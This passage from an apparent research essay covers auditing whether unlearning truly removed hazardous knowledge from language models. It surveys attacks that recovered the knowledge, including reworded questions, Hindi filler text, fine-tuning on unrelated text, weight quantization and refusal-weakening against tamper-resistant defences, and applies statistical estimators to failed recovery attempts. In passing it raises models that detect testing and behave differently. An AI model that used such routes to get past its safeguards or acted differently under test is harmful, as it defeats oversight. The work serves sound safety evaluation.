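- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make a version that gives harmful replies more often, samples from that version, and weights each harmful reply by how much less probable it is under the real model. The weighted average estimates probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. An auditor of an unlearned model might sample from the original model instead. She would miss any leak in a form that the original would hardly ever produce.
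- *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that forecasts from a small set of tasks hold for a larger one. It also points out that safety training which lowers every score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast may still be too low for the worst case. Unlearning that reduced every score equally would presumably have the same effect.
- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of very rare behaviours in twelve models. Its behaviour of interest is excessive use of computing resources, which is easier to measure than knowledge.

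### Tasks with several steps

Some recoveries take several steps. For example, an attacker who wants a laboratory procedure may have to get four separate facts out of the model. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study how far failures at separate steps limit an AI agent's chance of completing a whole task. Testers start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step and run it a few times from there.

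In a record from 2024, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four steps. If the four steps are equally hard, these forty failures put the success rate per step at no more than 8.8% with 97.5% confidence, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is 2.5%. The chance of completing the task depends on how much progress the attacker loses when she fails. If every failure sends her back to the start, she needs four successes in a row. These can begin at no more than B − 3 places among B attempts, so her chance is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. If she keeps her progress, she needs only four successes in total.

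| Attempts | Upper limit if each failure resets progress | Upper limit if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 169 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

The same record thus certifies a risk of at most 1% for 169 attempts in one case and for 10 in the other. A computer search raises the 169 to 185. The case with 10 attempts usually applies to someone extracting facts from an unlearned model, provided she can recognise a correct answer, because she can write down each fact as she gets it.

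Both figures rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, the chance of passing a step must be no higher than the testers' success rate for that step from the prepared state. They state that the audit does not test this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its earlier failures or reaches a state that is easier than the prepared one. It also fails if one hidden condition decides several steps at once, such as a prompt trick that unlocks all the removed knowledge. Suppose an agent passes every step in 5% of campaigns and none in the others. Testers who start a fresh campaign for each run will see a 5% success rate at each of two steps. The agent completes both steps in 5% of campaigns, but the calculated limit for two attempts is only 0.25%.

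### Extending a relearning curve

Published tests of whether relearning curves can be extrapolated are hard to find, and there is less reason to expect extrapolation to work for them than for independent attempts. The Beta model can be derived because a failed independent attempt leaves the next one as hard as before. In a relearning attack, every step changes the model, and there is no comparable argument for the shape of the curve.

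The prediction depends on the assumed shape of the recovery curve. Suppose an unlearned model scores 28% after 1,000 steps and 30% after 10,000, and the auditor counts 50% as recovery. If the score rises by the same amount with every step, recovery comes at 100,000 steps. If it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in steps, recovery takes 100 trillion. Two scores aren't enough to tell which shape is right. On a test of 1,273 questions, a rise of two percentage points may even be mostly chance.

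Sudden jumps make prediction harder still. If one mechanism hides all the knowledge, the score can stay flat until training breaks that mechanism, then rise sharply, much as training on five unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's score. A curve fitted to the flat part has no slope, so it predicts that the knowledge will never return, as the Beta model does when every attempt has failed.

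An auditor can instead treat the jump as an event that may happen at any step, but she must still assume how its probability changes during training. Suppose 59 runs with randomly chosen settings all reach 10,000 steps without recovery. Then, at 95% confidence, at most 5% of runs with settings chosen this way would recover within 10,000 steps. The table extends that limit to 100,000 steps.

| Chance of a jump at each step | Upper limit on runs that recover by 100,000 steps |
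|---|---|
| Falls with the square root of the steps taken | 15% |
| Stays constant | 40% |
| Grows in proportion to the steps taken | 99% |

The 59 failures are equally compatible with all three rows. Only a longer run can show which is closest.

Some jumps in score may be visible in advance in the model's probabilities. On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer changes only when the right option overtakes the others, so that option's probability can climb for thousands of steps while the score stays flat. An auditor who records this probability at each test should do the same for the reference model, because its probability for the right answers will also rise as it learns the subject.

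An auditor can also test her extrapolation method on positive controls, by fitting the first 1,000 steps of each attack and comparing the forecast with the result at 10,000. The controls should include models that recover late and abruptly, because a method that works on smooth curves may fail on those. Passing this test shows only that the method can predict results at ten times the number of steps it was fitted to, on models built like the controls. Without such a test, she can still report how many steps her runs covered and not extrapolate beyond them.

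## Estimating the attack routes nobody has found yet

A forecast for a larger budget still assumes that the attacker uses the auditor's methods. An attacker may instead use a different attack route, meaning a different kind of recovery attempt, such as rephrasing a question, training the model further or rounding off its weights. An auditor cannot test a route that nobody has thought of, but she can look at how often researchers have found new routes and how often those routes have disproved a claim that knowledge had been removed.

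### Claims and breaks since 2023

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) claimed to "effectively erase" a Llama 2 model's ability to recall the Harry Potter books with about one GPU-hour of training. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases specific to the books, with a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Then they trained the model to continue the original passages roughly as it would continue the same passages with the substitutes swapped in.

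Four months later, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) found that the model still had much of the knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a 77% drop in "Familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how far a model's completions draw on the books. But that score depends on the books' vocabulary, which the training had taught the model to avoid. On short trivia questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

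Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, needed only ten prompts to get two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, one of which credited the series to Terry Pratchett. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports reaching the same knowledge by asking in Russian. Lynch and colleagues had tried Russian and Spanish and found that the unlearning mostly carried over to both, though Llama 2 is weak in those languages. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) extracted the names of Harry's friends with soft tokens, but soft tokens can themselves supply the answers.

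The table adds later methods, among them SEAM, which like TAR is meant to keep people from training a published model for harmful uses.

| Method | Claim | Attack that got past it | Delay | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter unlearning (October 2023) | Recall of the books effectively erased | Trivia questions instead of story completions | 4 months | Short-answer score above the original model's |
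| RMU (2024) | Probes and adversarial prompts recover nothing | Training on a few unrelated examples | Under a year | WMDP biology 29.9% → 62.4% (original 64.4%) |
| ELM (October 2024) | Conceptual knowledge erased | Tampering, including further training | 4 months | 24% → 71% (original 70%) |
| ELM | The same | Unrelated Hindi text before the question | 8 months | About 30% → 57.3% (original 66.5%) |
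| TAR (August 2024) | Safeguards survive further training | Weakening refusals without training | 21 months | Harmful answers 4% → 62% |
| SEAM (2025) | Harmful training ruins the model's other abilities | Weakening refusals without training | 5 to 16 months | Harmful answers 0% → 96% |

The RMU break comes from work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, which *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes as almost completely undoing the unlearning.

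Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried rewriting WMDP questions as poems and conversations, translating them, removing technical terms, and putting English, Latin or Hindi filler text in front. Only the Hindi filler came close to restoring ELM's score, and they leave the reason to future work. An auditor who had tested filler text in only one language could easily have missed this attack.

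The last two rows come from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which counts harmful answers, not recovered facts. Its attacks fall outside the claims made for TAR and SEAM, which covered only resistance to training. Earlier work had already beaten such defences with small changes to the training, so the delays in the table are upper limits. The figures for TAR are also uncertain, because one of the paper's tables gives an attack success rate of 33% on the HarmBench requests and another gives 77%.

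Another route is to reduce the numerical precision of the weights, which people do routinely to run a model on cheaper hardware. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) ranks this among the easiest attacks because it needs neither clever prompts nor further training. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that storing each weight in 4 bits generally brought back more of the forgotten material than storing it in 8 bits.

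### The methods that have held

A few claims of robust unlearning have not been refuted, but the evidence for them comes mostly from their developers' own tests. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that rounding the weights, or training on 282 harmless documents, raised its model's probability of a hazardous answer by at most 0.1 points. Training on texts closer to the target was the strongest attack on every method the paper compared. After rounding to 4 bits, a model treated with MASC, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, still scored low on forgotten books, but its score for knowledge of forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. The method of Singh and colleagues, which teaches a model to reply "No idea", also resisted the relearning attacks they tried.

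RMU has resisted prompt attacks in tests by outsiders. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested five unlearning methods against optimised strings, multi-turn conversations and helpful text placed before the question. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 69.1% before unlearning.

| Method | Plain questions | Best attack |
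|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% |

OrthoGrad would have ranked ahead of ELM on plain questions alone. RMU resisted the attacks, but its score on 100 safe biology questions close in subject to the hazardous ones fell from 100% to 26%. The attacks may have failed partly because the model had lost much of its knowledge of biology.

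For older methods, "no known break" often meant that nobody had looked. Lynch and colleagues list which of eight kinds of stress test were used in each of 17 earlier papers. Nine papers used none of the tests. No paper tried jailbreak prompts or other languages, and only one tried further training.

### Good–Turing and Chao

Ecologists who catch insects in a forest want to know how many species they have missed, and the rare species in their sample provide most of the information about this. If many species turned up only once, there are probably more they haven't caught.

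Suppose researchers have made n finds, each a report that some route recovered knowledge, and f₁ routes appear exactly once among them. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next find is a new route ≈ f₁/n

Let p_i be the probability that a find uses route i. Among n finds, the probability that a given find is the only one to use its route is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), summed over all routes. This is also the probability that the nth find uses a route none of the first n − 1 used, so the share of n finds whose route appears only once equals, on average, the chance of finding a new route after n − 1 finds. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Good later forgot Turing's simple justification for it.

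Chao's estimator, from 1984, puts a lower bound on the number of routes not yet seen:

unseen routes ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ counts the routes seen exactly twice. It follows from an inequality between the expected numbers of routes seen zero, one and two times. The bound holds for those expected numbers, so in a particular sample it can come out too high.

Take an invented case with 40 finds, four routes seen once and two seen twice. The chance that the next find is new is about 4/40, or 10%, and at least 16/4 = 4 routes remain unseen. Both figures are rough. A common large-sample formula gives the 10% a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution:

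1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n)

where 1 − γ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence and 40 finds, this comes to 83 percentage points, which excludes almost nothing. Getting it down to five points would take about 10,300 finds.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers can collect that many with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program millions of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes and 4,944 paths, 447 of which had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. A crash would itself be a new path, so this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance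 of a crash. Twelve hours later, the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million.

In his data, Chao's estimator put the total at about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had settled at 5,408. So the 12-hour "lower bound" was too high, and the 24-hour one was correct but low.

Böhme's estimates cover only inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. AFL also changes its sampling in response to what it finds. When Böhme extrapolated the share of the code the tests had reached, the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the true figure was 83.3%. He attributes the difference to this adaptation.

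An auditor whose attempts have all failed would gain little from imitating the method, which would mean sorting the model's replies into types and counting the types that appear once (f₁). If there are three or more such types among n replies, the estimate f₁/n is no lower than the upper bound of about 3/n that she already has from n attempts without a success.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to failures of AI agents, such as leaking a password. A developer can check the paper's upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee. The method needs independent draws from a fixed distribution of tasks and a rule for deciding whether a failure is new. The rule must never reclassify an old failure as new when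 the list of known failures grows. Under these conditions, the chance of an unseen failure cannot rise as testing continues.

### Capture–recapture and reliability growth

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals, with m animals in both, the population is about n₁n₂/m.

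Suppose two teams attack the same unlearned model. One finds eight working routes, the other finds six, and four of these are the same. The estimated total is 8 × 6/4 = 12 routes. Together the teams have found ten, so an estimated two have not been found.

The calculation assumes the teams work independently. If the second team had read the first team's report and repeated six of its routes, the estimate would be eight, with none left to find. If the second team had avoided known routes to have something new to publish, and overlapped on only one, the estimate would be 48. An auditor can guard against both errors by keeping each team from seeing the other's work. Shostack had not read the full Harry Potter paper before he tried his prompts. He thinks this helped, because otherwise he would have assumed words such as "muggle" were gone and probably not have tried them.

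Software reliability growth models use the dates of the finds. One common model assumes a fixed number of faults, a, each equally easy to find, so that testers have found

a(1 − e^(−bt))

of them by time t, where b is the rate at which they find each one. If researchers found six routes in the first year and three in the second, the fitted total is 12, with three to go. Another standard model, in which finds grow with the logarithm of time, fits the same two years exactly and has no ceiling. The forecasts are 10.5 and 11 routes after three years, but 12 and 18 after ten. Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, where twelve times as much testing bought less than four times the reliability, suggests that late finds can keep coming for a long while.

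### Applying the estimators to the published record

The table sorts twenty published recoveries by route. Each work counts once for every route by which it recovered knowledge that a method was supposed to have hidden.

| Route | Works | Finds |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions or another question format | Lynch and colleagues; Shostack | 2 |
| Questions in another language | *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* | 1 |
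| Filler text before the question | *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*; Jang and colleagues | 2 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Lynch and colleagues; Łucki and colleagues; Che and colleagues; Diamant and colleagues | 4 |
| Further training on the subject | Lynch and colleagues; Deeb and Roger; Li and colleagues; Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | 4 |
| Further training on other texts | Łucki and colleagues; *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*; Che and colleagues | 3 |
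| Lower numerical precision | *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*; *Forgetting Only What Matters* | 2 |
| Soft tokens | *Soft Prompt Threats* | 1 |
| Repeated sampling | Reisizadeh and colleagues | 1 |

Three routes appear once and three appear twice. These counts give a 15% chance that the next find will be a new route and a lower bound of 1.5 unseen routes. Both estimates depend on how one draws the boundaries between routes.

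| Grouping | f₁ | f₂ | Next find is new | Unseen routes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 3 | 3 | 15% | 1.5 |
| First three rows merged | 2 | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Trivia questions and Shostack's allusions separated | 5 | 2 | 25% | 6.3 |

There is no standard for deciding which grouping is right. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that handle images as well as text, treats three techniques for rounding weights as separate attack configurations. A cautious auditor might prefer fine distinctions, since splitting routes usually raises f₁. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) similarly counts paraphrases separately, and therefore calls its novelty estimates upper bounds.

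Researchers also copy one another. Jang and colleagues modelled their prompts on those in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, and Diamant and colleagues reused Łucki's version of GCG. Copying makes a route found once count as a repeated find, so the list looks more complete than it is. Counting the two filler-text finds as one raises the estimated chance that the next find is a new route from 15% to 21%, and the lower bound on the number of unfound routes from 1.5 to 4.

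The published record is incomplete, because a researcher whose attack fails has little to publish and someone who plans to use a working attack has a reason to keep it secret. The 15% is therefore at best the chance that the next *published* find is new. It does not measure how much work that find will take or what a private attacker already knows.

The worst problem is that the estimators treat each find as a draw from a fixed set, but people invent new routes. One of the attacks in Kuo and colleagues' study depends on a 2024 discovery about how models represent refusal internally, so even a very large sample in 2023 had essentially no chance of including it. Each such discovery can raise the chance that the next route found will be new, which the assumptions of Li, Hays and colleagues rule out. Estimates from the record are best read as a warning that more routes probably exist, and a low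 estimate should not reassure anyone.

### How often new claims break

A count of broken claims needs no fixed set of routes. It does need an agreed attack and an agreed measure of success.

In Che and colleagues' tampering study, models treated with seven of eight unlearning methods regained at least 31 points on WMDP biology. If those methods were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that would break this way would run from 47% to nearly 100%. All three methods that Deeb and Roger attacked by further training also failed. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a rival, PDU, both do worse after training on the forgotten material, so the paper disclosed this weakness alongside its unlearning claim. Such training may also reteach the facts.

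Prompts give a lower rate, and it varies more between studies. Jang and colleagues got substantial recovery from one of eight methods, at least four of which were also in the tampering study. Diamant and colleagues used stronger attacks and gained more than 15 points on four methods in five. An auditor should therefore use the rate that matches her attacker's access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, the rate for tampering and further training applies. If the developer keeps the weights private and sells access, the rate for prompts fits better, though a developer that lets customers fine-tune the model has to consider both.

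These rates are biased in both directions. Papers about attacks tend to appear when the attacks work, and they concentrate on well-known methods, which makes breaks look more common. Developers of newer methods have also read about the old attacks and trained against them, so a rate from 2024 may be too high for a method from 2026. But many methods remain unbroken because no outsider has attacked them, which makes breaks look less common.

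The base rate also depends on the age of the methods counted. The delays in the record run from four months to almost two years, and ELM went eight months before anyone published the Hindi result. A method that appeared in June 2026 and has no known break by the autumn has had less time than that to be broken, so counting it as a success would lower the base rate mainly because it is new. A fairer count would follow each claim for a fixed period, say two years, and include only methods that outsiders had attacked with a stated budget. An auditor could use that rate as her starting belief about a new claim, before accounting for her own failed attempts.

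## Weighing failed attempts as Bayesian evidence

An auditor's prior is the probability she gives, before her attacks, that the model still has the knowledge. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much her failed attacks should lower that probability.

### When a failed search counts

Altman and Bland warned in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) that medical researchers often read too much into a failure to find something. They describe a trial that compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that 1,800 were needed. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of giving a statistically significant result. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments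 were equally effective.

At the usual threshold, a trial of two identical treatments also gives a significant result about 5% of the time. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 95% probable whether or not the treatments differed by that much, so it was not evidence for either view.

The slogan is still false as a general rule, as Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. If tracks in the snow around a cabin are more probable when a bear has visited than when none has, then snow without tracks is more probable when no bear has visited. Someone who looks and finds no tracks should therefore become less confident that a bear came. Someone who never looks learns nothing about whether a bear came, and neither does someone whose friend always covers up bear tracks, because the snow would be clean either way.

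Stephens points out that this argument doesn't establish how far confidence should fall. In a 2009 article on the same slogan, the philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. One of his examples is the search for fossils of intermediate species. If there were only a 1% chance of finding such a fossil even if the species had existed, finding none would give a ratio of 0.99, which is very weak evidence that the species never existed.

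### From failures to a probability

Let r be the prior probability that the model retains the knowledge, and S the combined detection power, the probability that at least one of the auditor's attacks would succeed if it does. If the model retains the knowledge, all the attacks fail with probability 1 − S. If the knowledge is gone, they are certain to fail. The probability of removal, once every attack has failed, is

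P(removed) = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r(1 − S)) = (1 − r) / (1 − rS)

When the attacks' combined power S is 0, they could not have worked, so their failure leaves the probability of removal at 1 − r. With r = 0.7, failed attacks with a combined power of 0.5 raise that probability from 30% to 46%, and failed attacks with a combined power of 0.99 raise it to 98%.

The formula assumes that no attack "recovers" knowledge from a model that lacks it. An auditor can come close to meeting this assumption by checking every apparent recovery against a reference model. S must then cover both the attack and the check, because a strict check also rejects some real recoveries.

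Counting each attack as a success or a failure also discards information. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five trials had significant results, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. An auditor could make the same mistake if she ran 24 attacks that each raised the model's score by too little to be significant and recorded 24 failures. She should pool the scores before judging whether the attacks failed.

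### Declaring a country free of a disease

Veterinary authorities already use this formula, because a country that wants to restrict imports may have to show that it is free of a disease and nobody can test every animal. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) showed how to calculate S from several sources of evidence using a scenario tree, a diagram that branches wherever something affects an animal's chance of infection or a test's chance of finding it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) calls this the current reference method.

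Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species…*, applied it to a fox tapeworm that can cause a deadly liver disease in people. Sweden, Finland and Norway had never found it on their mainlands and wanted to keep a rule that visiting pets must have worm treatment. For N animals of one species, the chance of at least one positive test is

1 − (1 − Se · P*)^N

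Se is the probability that the test detects an infected animal. P*, the design prevalence, is the share of animals that would have the parasite if it were in the country. Wahlström and colleagues set it at 1% for foxes, 0.01% for pigs and 0.02% for wild boars.

In 2000, Sweden examined 11 foxes, while meat inspectors looked at 8,966 pigs and 5,310 wild boars. Testing the foxes had about a 10% chance of detecting the parasite if it was present. Inspecting the other 14,000 animals added only about 1 percentage point, because inspectors who had never seen the parasite's small lesions would almost always miss them. With a prior of 0.5 and S of about 0.11, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite is 53%, as Wahlström and colleagues report. An audit that adds thousands of weak prompts to a few strong attacks may gain just as little from the prompts.

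They repeated the calculation for every year, raising the probability of infection each time to allow for new arrivals. By the end of 2009 the probability of freedom had reached 0.99 for Sweden. (A developer who trains a model further after an audit would need a similar allowance, since the training could bring knowledge in.)

Lowering the assumed prior probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2 raised Sweden's estimated probability of being free of infection in 2000 from 0.53 to 0.82, but left the 2009 estimate unchanged. Lowering the design prevalence in foxes from 1% to 0.05% cut Sweden's 2009 estimate to 0.54. Finland's stayed at 0.98 because biologists there had also dissected thousands of voles.

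About two months after this work appeared, Swedish scientists reported the country's first infected fox, which a hunter had shot in December 2010. Later estimates put the prevalence in Swedish foxes near 0.1%, a tenth of the assumed 1%. The find does not prove the 0.99 wrong, because the parasite may have arrived after 2009. But if it was already there at 0.1%, the 305 foxes that Sweden examined in 2009 would have included 0.3 infected animals on average. Wahlström and colleagues had mentioned this possibility.

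For an unlearned model, the counterpart of the design prevalence is the smallest amount of knowledge for which the auditor has measured the power of her recovery attempts. The formula supports the claim that the model knows less than that amount, but not that it knows nothing. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*…, on a virus in Danish dairy cattle, distinguishes the two claims by using a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds for the claim that infection is low and 0.02% for the claim that the country is free of it.

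Halsey (2025) draws a similar distinction for biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Equivalence tests can support the absence of a meaningful effect, but biologists need likelihood ratios or related measures to support the absence of any effect. Since 2013, European law has recognised countries only as having a "negligible risk" of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, rather than as free of it. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie* lists reasons for this, including the disease's long incubation and the lack of any test for living animals.

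### Attacks that fail together

Suppose the auditor's prior probability of retention is r = 0.7 and she runs five attacks, each with a power of 0.8. If the attacks are independent, all five will miss retained knowledge with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%. If all five fail, the probability of retention falls from 70% to 0.07%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that none of the five can reach any retained knowledge, and that otherwise they work as before. The chance that they all miss it is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, just over 10%, and the probability of retention after these failures is 19%.

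| Attacks, all failed | Retention if the attacks are independent | Retention with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 19.0% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 18.9% |

After three attacks, more of the same kind add almost no evidence. If the model retains the knowledge despite five failures, the probability that the knowledge lies in the blind spot is 99.7%, so almost all the remaining doubt concerns something these attacks can't test. Stephens's friend who covers the bear tracks creates this sort of blind spot, since looking at the snow for longer would not help.

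A different kind of attack does help. If a sixth attack has only a 50% chance of finding retained knowledge, but that chance is the same inside the blind spot as outside it, its failure lowers the probability of retention from 19% to about 10%.

Attacks can share blind spots. For example, five prompt attacks found almost nothing in the model treated with Representation Rerouting. A 10% chance that all the attacks miss knowledge the model has is not an especially pessimistic estimate, since ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes 29 independent positive controls, each detected by at least one attack.

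### Kaur's ceiling and discrimination

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one of its results can move the odds between two hypotheses within a fixed budget. Results that favour safety and results that favour danger have separate ceilings. For a set of prompts, a run with no harmful replies sets the ceiling for safety, and rescoring or regrouping those replies cannot raise it.

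Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds of retention. If five independent attacks with a power of 0.8 all fail, they provide 11.6 bits, which lowers the odds by a factor of 3,125. With the 10% blind spot, the same failures provide 3.3 bits, a factor of ten, and more attacks of that kind can't raise the evidence above that level. Similarly, Kaur argues that if a model notices when it is being tested and settles on a single policy for behaving during tests, all the evidence reaches the tester through that policy, so combining many sources can't reveal more than the policy lets through.

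The 11.6 bits assume that the attacks never succeed on a model without the knowledge. In general, let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on a safe one. Each failure then carries

κ = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))| bits

Kaur calls κ the discrimination of the procedure. The table gives values for some invented rates, most of them Kaur's. A campaign is a whole adaptive attack, however many prompts it takes.

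| Failed attempts | Success on unsafe models, q₁ | Success on safe models, q₀ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 |

About 4,400 failed prompts of the kind in the first row would give as much evidence as the single failed campaign in the second. The campaigns in the last row succeed on unsafe models as often as those in the second, but their failure gives no evidence because they would fail equally often on a safe model. Soft-token attacks come close to this case when they draw TOFU answers from models that never saw TOFU. The medical trial with a 5% chance of finding a real difference is another example, because q₁ and q₀ are both 5%.

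The attack success rate that developers usually publish corresponds at best to q₁. Kaur argues that a reader cannot weigh a failure at all without a rate measured on a positive control. q₀ is harder to estimate, but an upper limit on it gives a lower limit on κ, which errs on the side of caution.

One genuine recovery after unlearning shows that the model still has the knowledge, because a model without it can't produce it. Kaur's comparison of a safe and an unsafe model is different. Both can give harmful replies, so a single harmful reply can still favour the safe model. If the unsafe model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and the safe one half as often, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful replies gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the safe model. A test with one harmful reply still gives 2.8 bits, because the unsafe model would have been expected to give about five.

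Kaur also derives how much evidence a decision needs. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O₀ the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Release is the better choice only if the likelihood ratio of the clean result is at most

τ = 1/(L · O₀)

With r = 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. If L is 100, τ is 0.43%, and four independent attacks with a power of 0.8 are enough. If the attacks share a blind spot, they are enough only if the probability of that blind spot is below 0.43%. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 700 independent positive controls with no case where all four attacks miss.

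Kaur also suggests that a safety argument would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than the combined ceilings of its evidence allow, but leaves open how to combine them. Adding the ceilings would give the five attacks a total of 11.6 bits, even when the blind spot limits them to 3.3.

### Where the prior comes from

The analysis so far assumed r = 0.7. Someone with no prior opinion about the success rate can use Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a success probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 failed recovery attempts, that is 1/302, or 0.33%.

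Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. If the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it would rise tomorrow were about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood the cause of days and seasons. An auditor also has background information, since she knows that an unlearned model once had the knowledge and that similar claims of unlearning have failed. The rule also spreads belief evenly over all success rates, which gives a rate of exactly zero no weight, so no number of failures can justify concluding under the rule that the knowledge is gone.

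The prior r can be set from how earlier claims fared. Tampering broke seven of eight, and Jang and colleagues' prompts broke one of eight. These results suggest r = 0.875 for an attacker with the weights and 0.125 for one without them, though both figures carry the biases of the published record. After five independent failures at a power of 0.8, the probability of retention is at most 0.2% under either prior, so the choice hardly matters. With the 10% blind spot, the probability is 41% under the first prior and 1.4% under the second.

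A record gives a value for r but not for the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model has the knowledge. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and other software-reliability researchers developed, can handle such gaps. The assessor states the few beliefs she can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose an auditor has seen 300 attempts fail, and her only prior belief is that there is a 30% chance that the success rate is zero. The prior that makes her next attempt most likely to succeed puts the other 70% on a success rate of about 0.5%. That rate is high enough to matter and low enough to produce 300 failures by luck about a fifth of the time. Under this prior, the next attempt has a 0.17% chance of success, the highest chance that any prior consistent with her belief can give.

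The method is much less helpful for judging whether the knowledge remains. The worst prior now puts the 70% on a success rate so close to zero that 300 failures were practically certain, so the probability of retention doesn't change. To lower it, she has to add a belief about how rarely an attempt could succeed on a model that has the knowledge. The table assumes that the 300 failures are independent and that there are no blind spots, meaning any retained knowledge gives an attempt some chance of success.

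| Belief before the audit | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Probability of retention |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace: all success rates equally likely | 0.33% | 100%, by assumption |
| 30% chance of removal, otherwise all rates equally likely | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 30% chance of removal and nothing more, worst case | 0.17% | 70% |
| 30% chance of removal, otherwise a rate of at least 1%, worst case | 0.10% | 10% |

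The second and third rows share the same r and the same data, but in the second row the auditor assumes that there is very little hidden knowledge that is hard to reach. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the conservative approach to tests that may not be independent, which is closer to an auditor's situation.

### Should an auditor state a posterior?

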